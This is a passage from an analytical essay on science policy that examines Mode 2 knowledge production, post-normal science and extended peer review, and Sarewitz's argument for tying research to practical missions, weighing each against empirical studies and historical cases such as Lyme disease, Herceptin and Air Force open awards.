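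They attributed the change to universities training more researchers than they could employ. The rest went to companies, government laboratories and consultancies, where they could do research and also judge what universities produced. By turning out good graduates, universities "undermine their monopoly as knowledge producers". This matters for the delegation problem because a government has less reason to leave scientists to judge themselves when it can choose among many competent sellers of research and its own staff can assess a proposal without asking the applicant's colleagues. But consultants who hope for another contract aren't disinterested judges either.

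### Socially robust knowledge

In *Science's new social contract with society*, a 1999 essay in *Nature*, Gibbons set out what Mode 2 meant for the social contract. Under the old contract, scientists were expected to produce reliable knowledge, meaning results that other specialists could reproduce and agree on, and to communicate it to everyone else. A new contract would require "socially robust" knowledge, which is valid outside the laboratory as well as inside and comes from a wide group of experts that includes lay people. The public is less likely to contest such knowledge, having helped to produce it.

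The port example shows why the wider group might help. A model of the city's air could pass peer review while assuming that children breathe the air at their home addresses. Parents would know that the children spend the day at a school beside the lorry park. Correcting the model would make it more accurate, and explaining why does not require a new theory of knowledge.

The claim about contestation is different, because whether people accept a conclusion can depend on whether they helped to reach it rather than on whether it is true. Gibbons's example was genetically modified food. He allowed that scientists' knowledge of its health effects might be reliable, but said it would not be socially robust until a much wider section of the community had contributed. Consumers may have good reasons to refuse a safe food, such as dislike of the companies that sell it, but those reasons are not evidence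 about its health effects. Since Gibbons used one term for both accuracy and acceptance, a regulator told that a finding lacks social robustness can't know whether to order more tests or consult more of the public.

He also applied the idea to the Superconducting Super Collider, suggesting that physicists had failed to persuade other scientists and politicians of its wide benefit. This explanation fits the collider's lack of support from scientists in other fields, but it omits the rising cost.

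Under the new contract, scientists and the public would produce knowledge jointly. Gibbons suggested that every research proposal might include a plan for finding out whom the work could affect, including people who did not yet know that it could affect them. He wanted researchers to take on public accountability voluntarily, because he thought they would become defensive if governments simply demanded more of it. This would have sounded much like the old reliance on professional norms to a member of Congress who had sat through Dingell's hearings.

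Gibbons still treated independence as what scientists would get from the exchange. In *Engagement with the Community*, a talk at an Australian university, Gibbons (2005) argued that universities' future autonomy depended on their producing socially robust knowledge. They would keep their freedom by letting other people take part in research, rather than by promising later benefits.

### Weinberg's trans-science

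Post-normal science, the other theory, had a forerunner in Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. His 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science* described questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. He called them trans-scientific, a term that Daniel Sarewitz later took up.

One of Weinberg's examples was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers estimate it by listing the ways components could fail, measuring how often each component fails in tests, and combining the figures. The answer might be one in ten million per reactor per year. He distrusted such estimates because the number was so small and nobody could prove that the list of failures was complete. Nobody could measure the rate directly either, since that would mean building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years.

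Even that experiment would be a weak test of the estimate. If the estimate were right, the experiment's ten million reactor-years would produce one accident on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below one accident per ten million reactor-years, engineers would need about 30 million reactor-years without an accident.

Experience can refute a very low estimate of accident risk much sooner than it can confirm one. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one in ten million per reactor-year, we would expect 0.002 catastrophic accidents in that time. There have been at least two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The comparison is rough, because reactor designs differ and the estimate was not for Soviet ones. But at Fukushima a tsunami disabled the backup generators together,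 a kind of failure that a list of separate component faults can miss.

Weinberg included questions that were unanswerable for other reasons. Predicting what one person will do is trans-scientific because people vary too much, and deciding which field of science deserves more money is trans-scientific because it depends on values. A reply in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters to funders because money may help only with the second kind. Weinberg calculated that it would take eight billion mice to detect the genetic effect of a low dose of radiation. Researchers can now count new mutations in each animal by sequencing its whole genome, so they would need far fewer.

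He proposed that scientists first settle whatever they could by their usual methods. Opposing experts would then argue over the remaining trans-scientific issues before a board that could question them, as they already did when American companies applied to build reactors. Choices about values would be left to politics.

### The two axes of post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. They were interested in problems, mostly environmental ones, where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The term "post-normal" refers to the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", which is routine puzzle-solving within an accepted theory.

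They drew a diagram with uncertainty on the horizontal axis and decision stakes on the vertical axis. The stakes include all the costs, benefits and value commitments a decision involves. Curved boundaries divide the space into three zones, with ordinary basic research near the origin.

| Zone | Uncertainty | Decision stakes | Who judges quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Standard instruments and statistics can deal with it | Low, with a simple purpose | Specialists and users |
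| Professional consultancy | Someone must judge which theories and data to trust | Higher, with a client's purposes to serve | Specialists, users and clients |
| Post-normal science | Close to ignorance, or about ethics | High, with purposes in conflict | Everyone with a stake |

In the port city, measuring the soot outside a school would be applied science. An engineer who designs the school's ventilation acts as a professional consultant, since the building is unique and another competent engineer might design it differently. Deciding whether to double the size of the port would be post-normal, because nobody knows how much shipping there will be in thirty years or how it will affect children's lungs, and because dockworkers and parents want different things.

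An issue can move between zones. Funtowicz and Ravetz gave the example of lead in petrol. People eventually agreed that the danger to health was unacceptable, although the evidence was still inconclusive.

Funtowicz and Ravetz thought Weinberg's problems differed from applied science only in scale or feasibility. This is unfair, since he had included questions of value. The two accounts differ more in their recommendations. Weinberg kept lay people out of strictly scientific questions and let them contest the rest before a board, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted lay people to help judge the quality of the scientific evidence.

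A problem counts as post-normal if either the uncertainty or the stakes are high. But where the facts are well established and only the stakes are high, it isn't obvious why more people should check the facts. An industry that stands to lose from a new rule could also raise the stakes by fighting it, and so help create the conditions that entitle it to a place among the reviewers.

### What extended peers do

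Funtowicz and Ravetz called the larger group of reviewers an extended peer community. Ordinary peer reviewers read a paper and judge whether its methods support its conclusions. Extended peers may have no opinion on the statistics, but they can say whether the researchers have asked the right question and whether the data fit local conditions. For example, an average level of a poison may be adequate for general regulation but hide a dangerous peak on one street. Extended peers also bring evidence, such as informal surveys and leaked official documents.

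Lyme disease is the clearest of their cases. In 1975 two mothers from around Lyme, Connecticut, reported that an unusual number of local children had arthritis. Doctors had diagnosed juvenile arthritis, which does not normally occur in clusters. The mothers could notice the cluster because they knew their neighbours, whereas each doctor saw only some of the children. Yale researchers found 51 cases in three adjoining towns, and in the early 1980s scientists traced the disease to a bacterium carried by ticks.

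The mothers supplied a pattern and a reason to doubt the diagnosis. A reviewer of a paper on juvenile arthritis could not have done this, because there was no paper on the cluster to review. But it took specialists to find the ticks and the bacterium, so the case is better evidence for listening to lay people early than for giving them a say over the final result.

Funtowicz and Ravetz admitted that participation had drawbacks. They described how AIDS patients and activists had examined researchers' choice of problems, and noted that trials in which some patients unknowingly received no treatment had become harder to run. Such trials are often the best way to learn whether a drug works. Patients who refuse them may gain a chance of treatment now, but make it harder for later patients to know what to take.

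### How new was Mode 2?

Several critics thought Gibbons and colleagues had the history backwards. Godin asked in the title of a 1998 article whether they were *Writing Performative History*, meaning history that helps bring about what it claims to describe. In *The Dynamics of Innovation* (2000), Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff argued that Mode 2 was the original form of science, before universities took science over in the nineteenth century, and that Mode 1 was a later construction that helped justify scientists' autonomy. The Swedish policy scholar Olle Edqvist also regarded academic science as the more recent form.

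Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff offered a rival account, the triple helix, in which universities, industry and government each take on some of the others' work. Universities start companies, companies train researchers, and governments invest in new firms. Gibbons and colleagues expected universities to become one type of knowledge producer among many, but in the triple helix universities gain importance as sources of new industries. The growth of technology transfer offices fits this account, though most universities earn little from licensing, which is a reason not to overstate this evidence.

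The wartime Radiation Laboratory at MIT partly supports the critics. It worked on a problem set by its users, combined several disciplines, brought together people from many institutions and closed when the war ended. The army and navy judged its radar sets by whether they worked in combat. It had most of the features of Mode 2 half a century before the term appeared. But it worked in secret and answered to officers rather than the public, so it lacked the social accountability of Mode 2. If anything in Mode 2 was new in the 1990s, it was probably the demand that people outside government and science help set problems and judge results.

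Examples of Mode 2 research are easier to establish than a general shift towards it. In their 1994 book, Gibbons and colleagues claimed "sufficient empirical evidence" that a distinct set of practices was emerging. In *‘Mode 2’ Revisited*, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons (2003) replied to critics that neither that book nor its successor had been meant as an empirical study. The thesis had also become stronger. The 1994 book said that Mode 2 was supplementing Mode 1, while the 2003 paper described the thesis as one in which the old paradigm "was being superseded". Evidence that ordinary university science is still common counts against the later version but not the earlier one.

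Hessels and van Lente (2008), in *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, reviewed the scholarly response to Mode 2 and compared it with seven other accounts of how science was changing. They concluded that Mode 2 identified important trends but had severe conceptual problems, and they recommended separating its five claims and testing each. This seems right, because growth in papers with authors from several institutions supports the claim about diversity but does not show whether researchers have become more reflective or whether more reviewers are involved.

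### Description and recommendation

The 1994 book said it made no judgement about whether the trends were good or bad, but it also called Mode 2 "irreversible" and told governments to make their research institutions more open and to act as brokers among producers of knowledge. This advice doesn't follow from the trends alone. A government that believed in Mode 2 could instead protect the remaining basic research, on the grounds that everyone else was already funding practical research. Nowotny and colleagues later accepted that their neglect of power was one of the most significant weaknesses of both books. The historian Dominique Pestre had made the related complaint that they gave too little weight to the political choices behind changes in science.

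Post-normal science depends less on history than Mode 2 does. Its diagram sorts problems, some of which would have all four characteristics even if research had not changed since 1945. Its recommendation to extend peer review needs separate support. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) insisted that they were arguing from the need for good evidence, not from a general wish for more democracy. In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) nevertheless called the extended peer community an "essentially political idea" and thought the theory would soon become obsolete unless somebody renewed it.

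### Participation as a political weapon

If extended review is partly political, people with political aims will use it. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff 2003) describes an American example. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency set a strict limit on fine particles in the air, relying partly on a Harvard study of six cities. Senator Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, wanted the researchers' data. In 1998 he added a last-minute amendment to a spending bill, giving the public access to data from publicly funded research. The Clinton administration limited this access to data from research that agencies had used in making policy.

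Openness was a reasonable demand, given how much the rule would cost. But Jasanoff pointed out that disclosure could also let any interested party attack the science on political grounds, and that research had consistently found that transparency can make controversies worse. The Health Effects Institute, a jointly funded body that Guston used as a model of a boundary organization, handled the same study differently. It obtained the data in confidence, had independent scientists repeat the analysis, and reported in 2000 that the main findings held up.

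Lyme disease later became a political dispute too. Some patients and doctors believed that the infection could persist for years and needed months of antibiotics. The Infectious Diseases Society of America rejected long treatment in its 2006 guidelines because trials had not shown that it worked. Connecticut's attorney general then opened an antitrust investigation into how the society had written the guidelines. The society agreed to a review by an independent panel, which upheld every recommendation in 2010. Local knowledge had helped discover the disease, but it was a poor guide to whether a drug cured it, because people with lingering symptoms often improve without treatment.

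Funtowicz and Ravetz had foreseen participants who treated scientists as "hired guns" or ignored any evidence against their case. They asked whether such people were legitimate members of an extended peer community, but did not answer. A funding agency would need an answer before it could decide whom to invite.

Jasanoff still supported participation, but thought formal procedures were not enough, because they often come too late and favour people with time and specialist knowledge. She wanted officials to examine how they had framed a problem, who was most vulnerable, who would gain or lose, and how people could learn from experience.

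### Influence on policy and research

Both theories had readers in government. Nowotny and colleagues reported that politicians and civil servants adopted Mode 2 enthusiastically, as did researchers in newer universities and in professional fields such as management, who had most to gain from it. British research councils and assessment panels appointed representatives of research users. In 2001 the European Commission promised guidelines on expert advice after a working group had studied how to democratise expertise. In the 1990s the NSF in the United States began asking reviewers to consider a proposal's wider social implications as well as its technical merit.

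The theories did not necessarily cause these changes. Nowotny and colleagues presented the growing control of research priorities as a source of their analysis. Jasanoff linked the NSF's new criteria to the fraud investigations of the 1980s, and observers attributed much of the British concern about public trust to mad cow disease. The milder parts of the theories have lasted better than the ambitious ones. In *Science must reinforce its social contract*, Gluckman asks researchers to engage more with policymakers, business and civil society, which is a much smaller demand than producing knowledge jointly with the public.

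Most of the evidence on whether participation changes research comes from medicine. In *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (2015), Sally Crowe and colleagues compared registered trials with the questions that British patients and clinicians had jointly ranked highest. Drugs made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the joint priorities, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians apparently want more research on treatments such as physiotherapy and counselling, but the comparison does not show that funders followed their advice.

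*Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (2018), by Joanna Crocker and colleagues, pooled earlier studies and found that involving patients and the public raised the odds of people enrolling in a trial by about 16 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 34 per cent. If 50 in every hundred people invited would have enrolled anyway, involvement would raise that to about 54. Larger trials can detect smaller effects, so involvement may help researchers find things they would otherwise miss, but Crocker and her colleagues did not measure what the trials discovered.

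## Sarewitz's case for tying science to missions

Daniel Sarewitz, who trained as a geologist and worked for George Brown's House science committee, wanted the users of research to help set its goals. In *Frontiers of Illusion* (1996) he attacked five myths that he thought underlay American science policy. These were that more science always brings more public benefit, that any scientifically sound line of research is as likely as any other to prove useful, that scientists meet their obligations by doing careful work, that research can settle political disputes, and that discoveries are separate from their moral and practical consequences.

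Twenty years later he was harsher in *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay in The New Atlantis, calling Bush's sentence about the free play of free intellects a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". The book had mainly questioned what scientists' freedom did for society, but the essay also argued that freedom from outside goals was ruining the science itself.

### The argument

The argument of the essay runs roughly as follows:

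1. Military missions, rather than free curiosity, steered the research behind most of the important technologies of the postwar period.
2. Working technology tests whether science is right. If a jet flies or a vaccine protects a child, the scientists must have understood something real.
3. Without such a test, scientists judge one another by papers, citations and grants, and their research drifts away from both truth and usefulness.
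4. Much of today's publicly funded science, above all in biomedicine, has no such test or fails it.
5. Science that is supposed to solve problems therefore needs practical goals, and managers who answer to the people with the problems.

Sarewitz supported the claim about military missions with short histories. The first digital computer cost about $500,000 in the 1940s and had no commercial use, but the army wanted it to calculate the paths of shells. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, and the air force and navy paid for decades of improvements because they expected jets to outfly propeller planes in combat. He traced eleven of thirteen essential iPhone technologies to military investment.

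In these histories the military was a customer as well as a funder. It could specify what a device had to do, buy early versions that no company would have wanted, and refuse the ones that failed.

### The Army's breast cancer programme

Sarewitz's longest example concerns Fran Visco, a Philadelphia trial lawyer who had breast cancer and became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition. In February 1992 the coalition met researchers, and together they decided that the field could make good use of another $300 million. Because of the way Congress divided its budget that year, most of the money had to come from defence, and in November the Army received $210 million for breast cancer research.

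The director of the National Cancer Institute told Visco that the institute's priorities came from the research community and were hard to change. Major General Richard Travis, who ran the Army's research and development, promised patients a role in decisions. Patients took part in planning and in the final choice of projects, and later in reviewing proposals.

In its first round of grants, in 1993 and 1994, the programme funded Dennis Slamon, who was working on a treatment aimed at a protein that some breast tumours overproduce. NIH's reviewers had turned the project down several times. Sarewitz wrote that the Army's grants "led directly" to Herceptin, one of the most important breast cancer drugs of recent decades. Slamon had doubted that lay people could contribute to peer review, but later credited them with the programme's willingness to fund unorthodox ideas.

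The dates do not support such a large claim. Arjun Raj, a biologist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in *Response to New Atlantis piece about "Saving Science"* (2016) that the drug company Genentech had started a clinical trial of Herceptin in 1992, and that the drug rested on many earlier basic discoveries. The Army may have helped to finish Herceptin, but it did not start it. The NIH rejections are also better evidence for Isenson's advice that every field should have several funders than for tying science to missions, because a second funder with no mission might have taken the project too.

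After twenty years and $2 billion, Visco herself was disappointed and asked what the money had achieved. "At some point," she told Sarewitz, "you really have to save a life." She had watched researchers rush from one fashionable topic to the next and build careers around single genes.

Sarewitz explained that the Army could award grants for breast cancer but could not coordinate everyone else involved in producing a treatment, as the Defense Department had done with weapons. This explanation is plausible, but it makes his recommendation much harder to follow. By his own account, the programme's clear goal, determined sponsor and users on its panels were not enough, and no health agency designs, orders and buys cancer drugs the way the air force buys aircraft.

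There had also been more progress than Visco's question implied. The American death rate from breast cancer fell by more than 40 per cent between 1989 and 2022, although the number of deaths stayed near 40,000 a year because the population grew and aged. Jennifer Caswell-Jin and colleagues (2024) estimated that better treatment accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in deaths that medicine had achieved by 2019, and screening for the rest. They did not estimate the Army's contribution separately.

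The coalition began organising research itself in 2010. About thirty scientists joined its Artemis Project, which began by trying to develop a preventive vaccine, and the coalition set 2020 as the deadline for ending breast cancer. An editorial in *Nature* replied that discoveries cannot be made to a deadline. Visco regarded this as an excuse, and staked the coalition's credibility on making at least major progress by that date. When the deadline passed, the disease was still killing more than 40,000 American women a year. This suggests that a date chosen to put pressure on scientists is a poor forecast of what they can do, though it is little evidence about the quality of the vaccine research.

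### A cancelled project and a blood test

Jeff Marqusee, a physicist who ran environmental research for the Defense Department, is a better example for Sarewitz's case. Marqusee's programmes found cheaper ways to clean polluted groundwater and produced research that allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to tighten its standards for lead on Army bases. They also worked out how to protect the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests on bases in the south-east, without stopping training there. Marqusee let scientists decide how to do the work, but he told his staff that their constituency was the people who would use the results, not researchers.

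Marqusee once funded a basic research project that was meant to warn base managers when their activities were harming a protected species, before its numbers collapsed. At a review he learned that the researcher was measuring dozens of biological markers, such as stress hormones, and would end up with a long list of correlations. He ended the project. He admitted that it might have had some useful spin-off, and said that the NSF would never have canceled it.

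He had good statistical reasons to worry. If a researcher tests 40 independent markers that have nothing to do with a bird's decline, and accepts any result that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, two will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. A stricter threshold would have removed most of these flukes, but it would not have answered Marqusee's main objection, that even a genuine correlation would not show a manager why the birds were dying. Only someone who knew what the manager needed could have raised that objection, and peer reviewers often lack that knowledge.

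It is unknown whether he was right to stop, because nobody can know what the project would have discovered if it had continued. The same is true of the other projects his programmes turned away.

Sarewitz also praised A. J. Kumar, a Harvard doctoral student who had spent two years in a South African village and then developed a fifteen-minute test for sickle-cell disease that cost less than a dollar. Raj was unimpressed, because laboratories announce cheap diagnostic tests all the time. A field trial in Zambia, which Kumar and his colleagues published in 2014, gave some support to Raj's doubts. The better version of the test identified 86 per cent of the people who had the disease but correctly ruled it out in only 60 per cent of those who did not.

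If 20 of 1,000 children had sickle-cell disease, the test would find about 17 of them and wrongly flag 392 healthy children, so only one positive result in 24 would be correct. The trial was disappointing for Kumar's invention, but it supports Sarewitz's view of technology as a test, because using the device on patients exposed a weakness that the first laboratory results had not.

### Military money and military direction

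Like Hindsight and TRACES, histories that begin with the iPhone leave out research that led nowhere. They also tend to treat military funding as military direction. The Office of Naval Research funded much research that had little to do with ships, so some of the eleven technologies that Sarewitz credits to the military may have come from work that scientists chose freely.

Economists have tried to avoid the first problem by starting with the spending. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention that OSRD funded during the Second World War. Wartime research created clusters of invention around the country and increased the number of high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Nearly all of OSRD's work was applied, so this is good evidence that directed research can bring civilian benefits for decades.

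OSRD's wartime record is weaker evidence about directed research in peacetime. OSRD could draw on the basic research of the 1930s, and the armed services were eager to use whatever worked. In their history of the wartime model, Gross and Sampat warn against generalising from that war to other settings.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied more recent defence research, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more productive than it is. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. They found that when a government spent 10 per cent more on research in an industry, companies in that industry raised their own research spending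 by roughly 5 per cent, and productivity also rose.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that military research merely takes scientists away from civilian work. But both studies compare higher and lower funding. Showing that the mission mattered, and not just the budget, would require comparing directed and undirected research with the same funding. The later study of the military's retreat from universities in the 1970s has the same limitation, because the universities lost the military's money and guidance at the same time.

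### Open and specified topics

The Air Force has come closest to running that comparison, though only for applied research. It gives research awards to small companies under a programme that grew out of RANN's 1977 competition. In the usual competitions, the Air Force asks for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

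In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) followed 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cut-off. Companies just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so if the winners do better later, the award is the likely reason.

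An open award raised a company's chance of later winning a military contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points; the sample average was about 17 per cent. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. The specified awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth $150,000, three times as much as the open ones. They made a company more likely to win further small-business awards, which is worrying because some firms depend on such awards and never sell anything to the military.

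The difference in results is not only a matter of who applied. The open competitions drew younger companies, many from places like Silicon Valley, which might have done better under any rules. But several checks by Howell and colleagues showed that openness also helped companies that had applied to specified competitions before, and that specified awards produced more patenting when their topics were less narrow.

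Howell's study is a problem for the view that a funder should say what it wants, but it is less of a problem for Sarewitz. The winners of open awards still had to satisfy a user, because they had to look for a partner in the Air Force who might buy their technology. The Air Force did not try to specify the technology in advance, and the companies knew more than it did about what they could make. A university chemist is in a different position, because there may be no customer until long after the research is done.

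### Useful results in unexpected places

A manager like Marqusee has to recognise which projects serve the goal, and evidence from NIH suggests that this is often difficult. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a quirk in how NIH awards grants. Panels of specialists grade proposals about many diseases together, but each institute pays for the proposals on its own list, in order, until its money runs out. One proposal can therefore be funded while another of similar quality is not, because one concerned cancer and the other diabetes.

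They compared areas of research that were lucky in this way with areas that were not, and traced the results through papers to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million of NIH money led to a net increase of 2.3 patents. A large share of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the institute had funded research on. An official at the cancer institute who judged these grants only by new cancer drugs would have undervalued them and might have cancelled some.

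An individual grant's aim also seems to matter less than one might expect. According to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an MIT summary of a related study by Azoulay and others, about 35 per cent of disease-oriented NIH grants led to patents, mostly through papers that companies later cited, compared with 30 per cent of other NIH grants. Sarewitz would predict a gap in this direction, but a legislator who had read his essay would have expected a much bigger one. However, NIH is a mission agency, so even the researchers with its least practical grants knew they were working on human health.

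Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied how long a funder should wait for results. They compared 73 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and depended mostly on ordinary grants. The institute supports people rather than projects, reviews them every five years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. An NIH grant is usually shorter and pays for a project the applicant described in advance.

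The Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier papers, as one would expect if freedom leads people to take risks. The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and it may have spotted promise that the prizes missed. Sarewitz could also object to the use of citations, which he distrusts because scientists award them to one another.

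### Replies from scientists

In 2017 The New Atlantis printed replies to Sarewitz under the title *Must Science Be Useful?* Several correspondents listed discoveries that no one had commissioned. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, named antibiotics, nuclear fission, monoclonal antibodies and the X-ray methods that revealed the structure of DNA. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer at Nottingham, added the World Wide Web, which came from a particle physics laboratory, and Wi-Fi, which uses techniques from radio astronomy. He also quoted the physicist J. J. Thomson on the use of X-rays to find bullets in wounded soldiers. Thomson said that research aimed at that problem might have produced better probes but would not have produced X-rays.

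Sarewitz answered that Alexander Fleming was looking for ways to fight infection when he found penicillin, that the Web solved a practical problem of sharing information, and that radio astronomy began when Bell Labs tried to reduce noise on overseas telephone calls. These examples are accurate, but the telephone calls used radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz had produced in the 1880s to test a theory and for which he saw no use. Either side can support its case by tracing the history back one more step.

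The writer Kenneth Silber told the story of rapamycin. Canadian scientists collected soil on Easter Island in the 1960s, at first to find out why the islanders did not get tetanus. In the early 1970s Suren Sehgal, a researcher at a drug company searching such samples for antimicrobials, found a bacterium that made a new compound, rapamycin. It killed fungi, but it also suppressed the immune system and so seemed useless as a drug. When the laboratory closed in 1983, the company was about to destroy the compound, but Sehgal kept some in his freezer. Doctors now use rapamycin to stop patients from rejecting transplanted organs.

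This is a poor example of undirected discovery, which is how Silber presented it, because Sehgal's employer was looking for a particular kind of drug. It better supports the argument against ending projects too soon. By Marqusee's standard, the company was right to give up on an antifungal drug that suppressed patients' immune systems.

The most useful reply came from Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons and energy laboratory, and Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard. They agreed that science and technology often advance fastest together, as they did with the transistor. Keeping physicists away from engineers in 1947 would have delayed it. But they denied that this is always so. Physicists developed quantum mechanics mainly out of curiosity, and insisting on a use in 1925 would have got in the way. Quantum mechanics then progressed alongside electronics for decades,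 and is now beginning to do the same with quantum computing.

Tsao and Narayanamurti also noted that a scientist may need to study something of no practical interest. Geneticists, for example, study fruit flies because inheritance is easy to observe in them. Tsao and Narayanamurti's view is more believable than either extreme, but they offered no test for what stage a field has reached, which is hard for a funder to tell.

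Sarewitz conceded more in his answer than he had in the essay. He wrote that governments should support the pure search for knowledge and protect it from demands for relevance. He borrowed Alvin Weinberg's proposal to treat the purest science as overhead, funded at a fixed fraction of everything else the government spends on research and technology. If Congress set the fraction at a tenth, $50 billion for directed work would come with $5 billion for curiosity-driven research. Bush's supporters could accept that principle and argue about the fraction. Sarewitz still rejected free inquiry as the foundation for a public effort to improve people's lives.

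### Why results fail to replicate

Sarewitz's claim that undirected science becomes unreliable is the most original part of his argument. He cited a biotechnology company that could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark studies and a psychology project that replicated 39 of 100 experiments. More than a thousand papers on breast cancer had used a cell line that turned out to come from skin cancer.

Later work has mostly supported his alarm about biomedicine. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers and reported in 2021 that the typical effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original. A network of Brazilian laboratories repeated dozens of common biomedical experiments and reported in 2025 that fewer than half had succeeded, whichever of its five criteria was used.

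Sarewitz's fullest example is Alzheimer's disease. Mice do not develop it naturally, so researchers breed strains with some feature of the disease, such as deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, and look for compounds that help. Many compounds help the mice, but of the 244 that reached human trials between 2002 and 2012, American regulators approved only one, and it does not work very well. Susan Fitzpatrick, a neuroscientist who led a foundation that funds brain research, told Sarewitz that scientists were treating the feature they had bred into the mice rather than the disease itself. She thought they kept using mice because mouse experiments reliably produced data for the next paper and grant.

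The record has improved a little since he wrote. In 2023 regulators gave full approval to lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid and slowed patients' decline by about a quarter over eighteen months. The benefit is modest, and patients and doctors disagree about whether it justifies the risks, but the amyloid research did make some progress.

A larger problem with the example is that Alzheimer's research has a practical goal. So does cancer research, which Congress made a national mission in 1971. Drug companies paid for many of the failed trials and stood to lose fortunes if results in mice didn't hold in humans, but they relied on mice because they had nothing better. Some of the least practical science, on the other hand, is very dependable. Sarewitz himself praised the detection of gravitational waves, which has no application in sight and which detectors have since repeated many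 times. If the lack of a practical goal made research unreliable, physics should be less reliable than medicine.

Unreliable results can arise whoever sets the research questions. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and 5 per cent of the false ideas pass the test by luck. Large studies that detect 80 per cent of the true effects would give 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of the positive results would be right. Small studies that detect only 20 per cent would give 20 correct findings and the same 45 false ones, so 31 per cent of the positive results would be right. A mission that pursued unlikely ideas could do worse. If only 20 of the 1,000 ideas were true, only about a quarter of the positive results from large studies would be right.

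Career incentives make this worse, since a scientist who needs papers gains more from many small studies than from one large one, and journals prefer positive results. Sarewitz described these pressures at length but thought they did so much damage only because science had lost its connection with technology. One way to test this is to change the incentives while leaving scientists free to choose their subjects. Some psychology journals now do this with registered reports, which they accept or reject before the researchers have results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44 per cent of registered reports did.

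Something similar happened in research with an obvious practical purpose. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large NIH-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure. Neither comparison is an experiment. Psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas, and a new heart drug has less room to help when ordinary care is already good. But the differences are large, and neither reform required taking the choice of subject away from scientists.

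Technology does catch errors. The company that tested the 53 cancer studies wanted to make drugs from them, so its scientists had a practical reason, which journal readers lacked, to care whether the findings were right. But this check is slow and expensive, and it tests less than Sarewitz suggested, because a technology can work even when the theory used to explain it is partly wrong. Steam engines ran, and the limit on their efficiency that Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 was correct, even though he wrongly believed that heat was a fluid.

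### How missions fail

Missions fail too, and Sarewitz's essay includes several examples. He wrote that bureaucracy, interference from Congress and expensive weapons such as the F-35 fighter had drained much of the Pentagon's creativity. He also cited the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository in Nevada, where more than 25 years and $15 billion of safety research ended in political gridlock. He used it to illustrate trans-science, but it was also a directed programme with a practical goal, a responsible agency and a customer waiting for the result. The people of Nevada had not agreed to the repository, and research could not secure their agreement.

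Brooke Struck, a policy analyst who sympathised with Sarewitz, warned in The New Atlantis against letting users capture research in place of scientists. He wrote that companies and governments often want what sells, which is not necessarily what works. Struck wanted users to help set the agenda and design studies, but not to have the only say, and Sarewitz agreed.

A mission can also have too many goals to guide anyone. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with artificial intelligence, began with 26 challenges. Good Science Project reported in 2026 on Dan Turner-Evans's argument that no real moonshot could pursue so many, and added that the programme had since taken on more agencies and goals. Managers have little reason to turn down a project when almost any project would serve some goal on the list.

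Mission agencies also don't always stop what is not working. The same department upgraded a fusion experiment at Princeton, ran it for ten weeks in 2016 and shut it down when a magnet coil failed. Ten years later it had still not restarted. The department asked Congress for nearly $100 million for it in 2025 and about $50 million a year after that, and still described it in budget documents as a world-leading facility. Long repairs may be justified for such a machine, but the department's officials had built it and had to defend its budget, so they were less free than Marqusee to decide that it no longer served its purpose.

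## Economic rivalry with Japan and China as a reason to fund science

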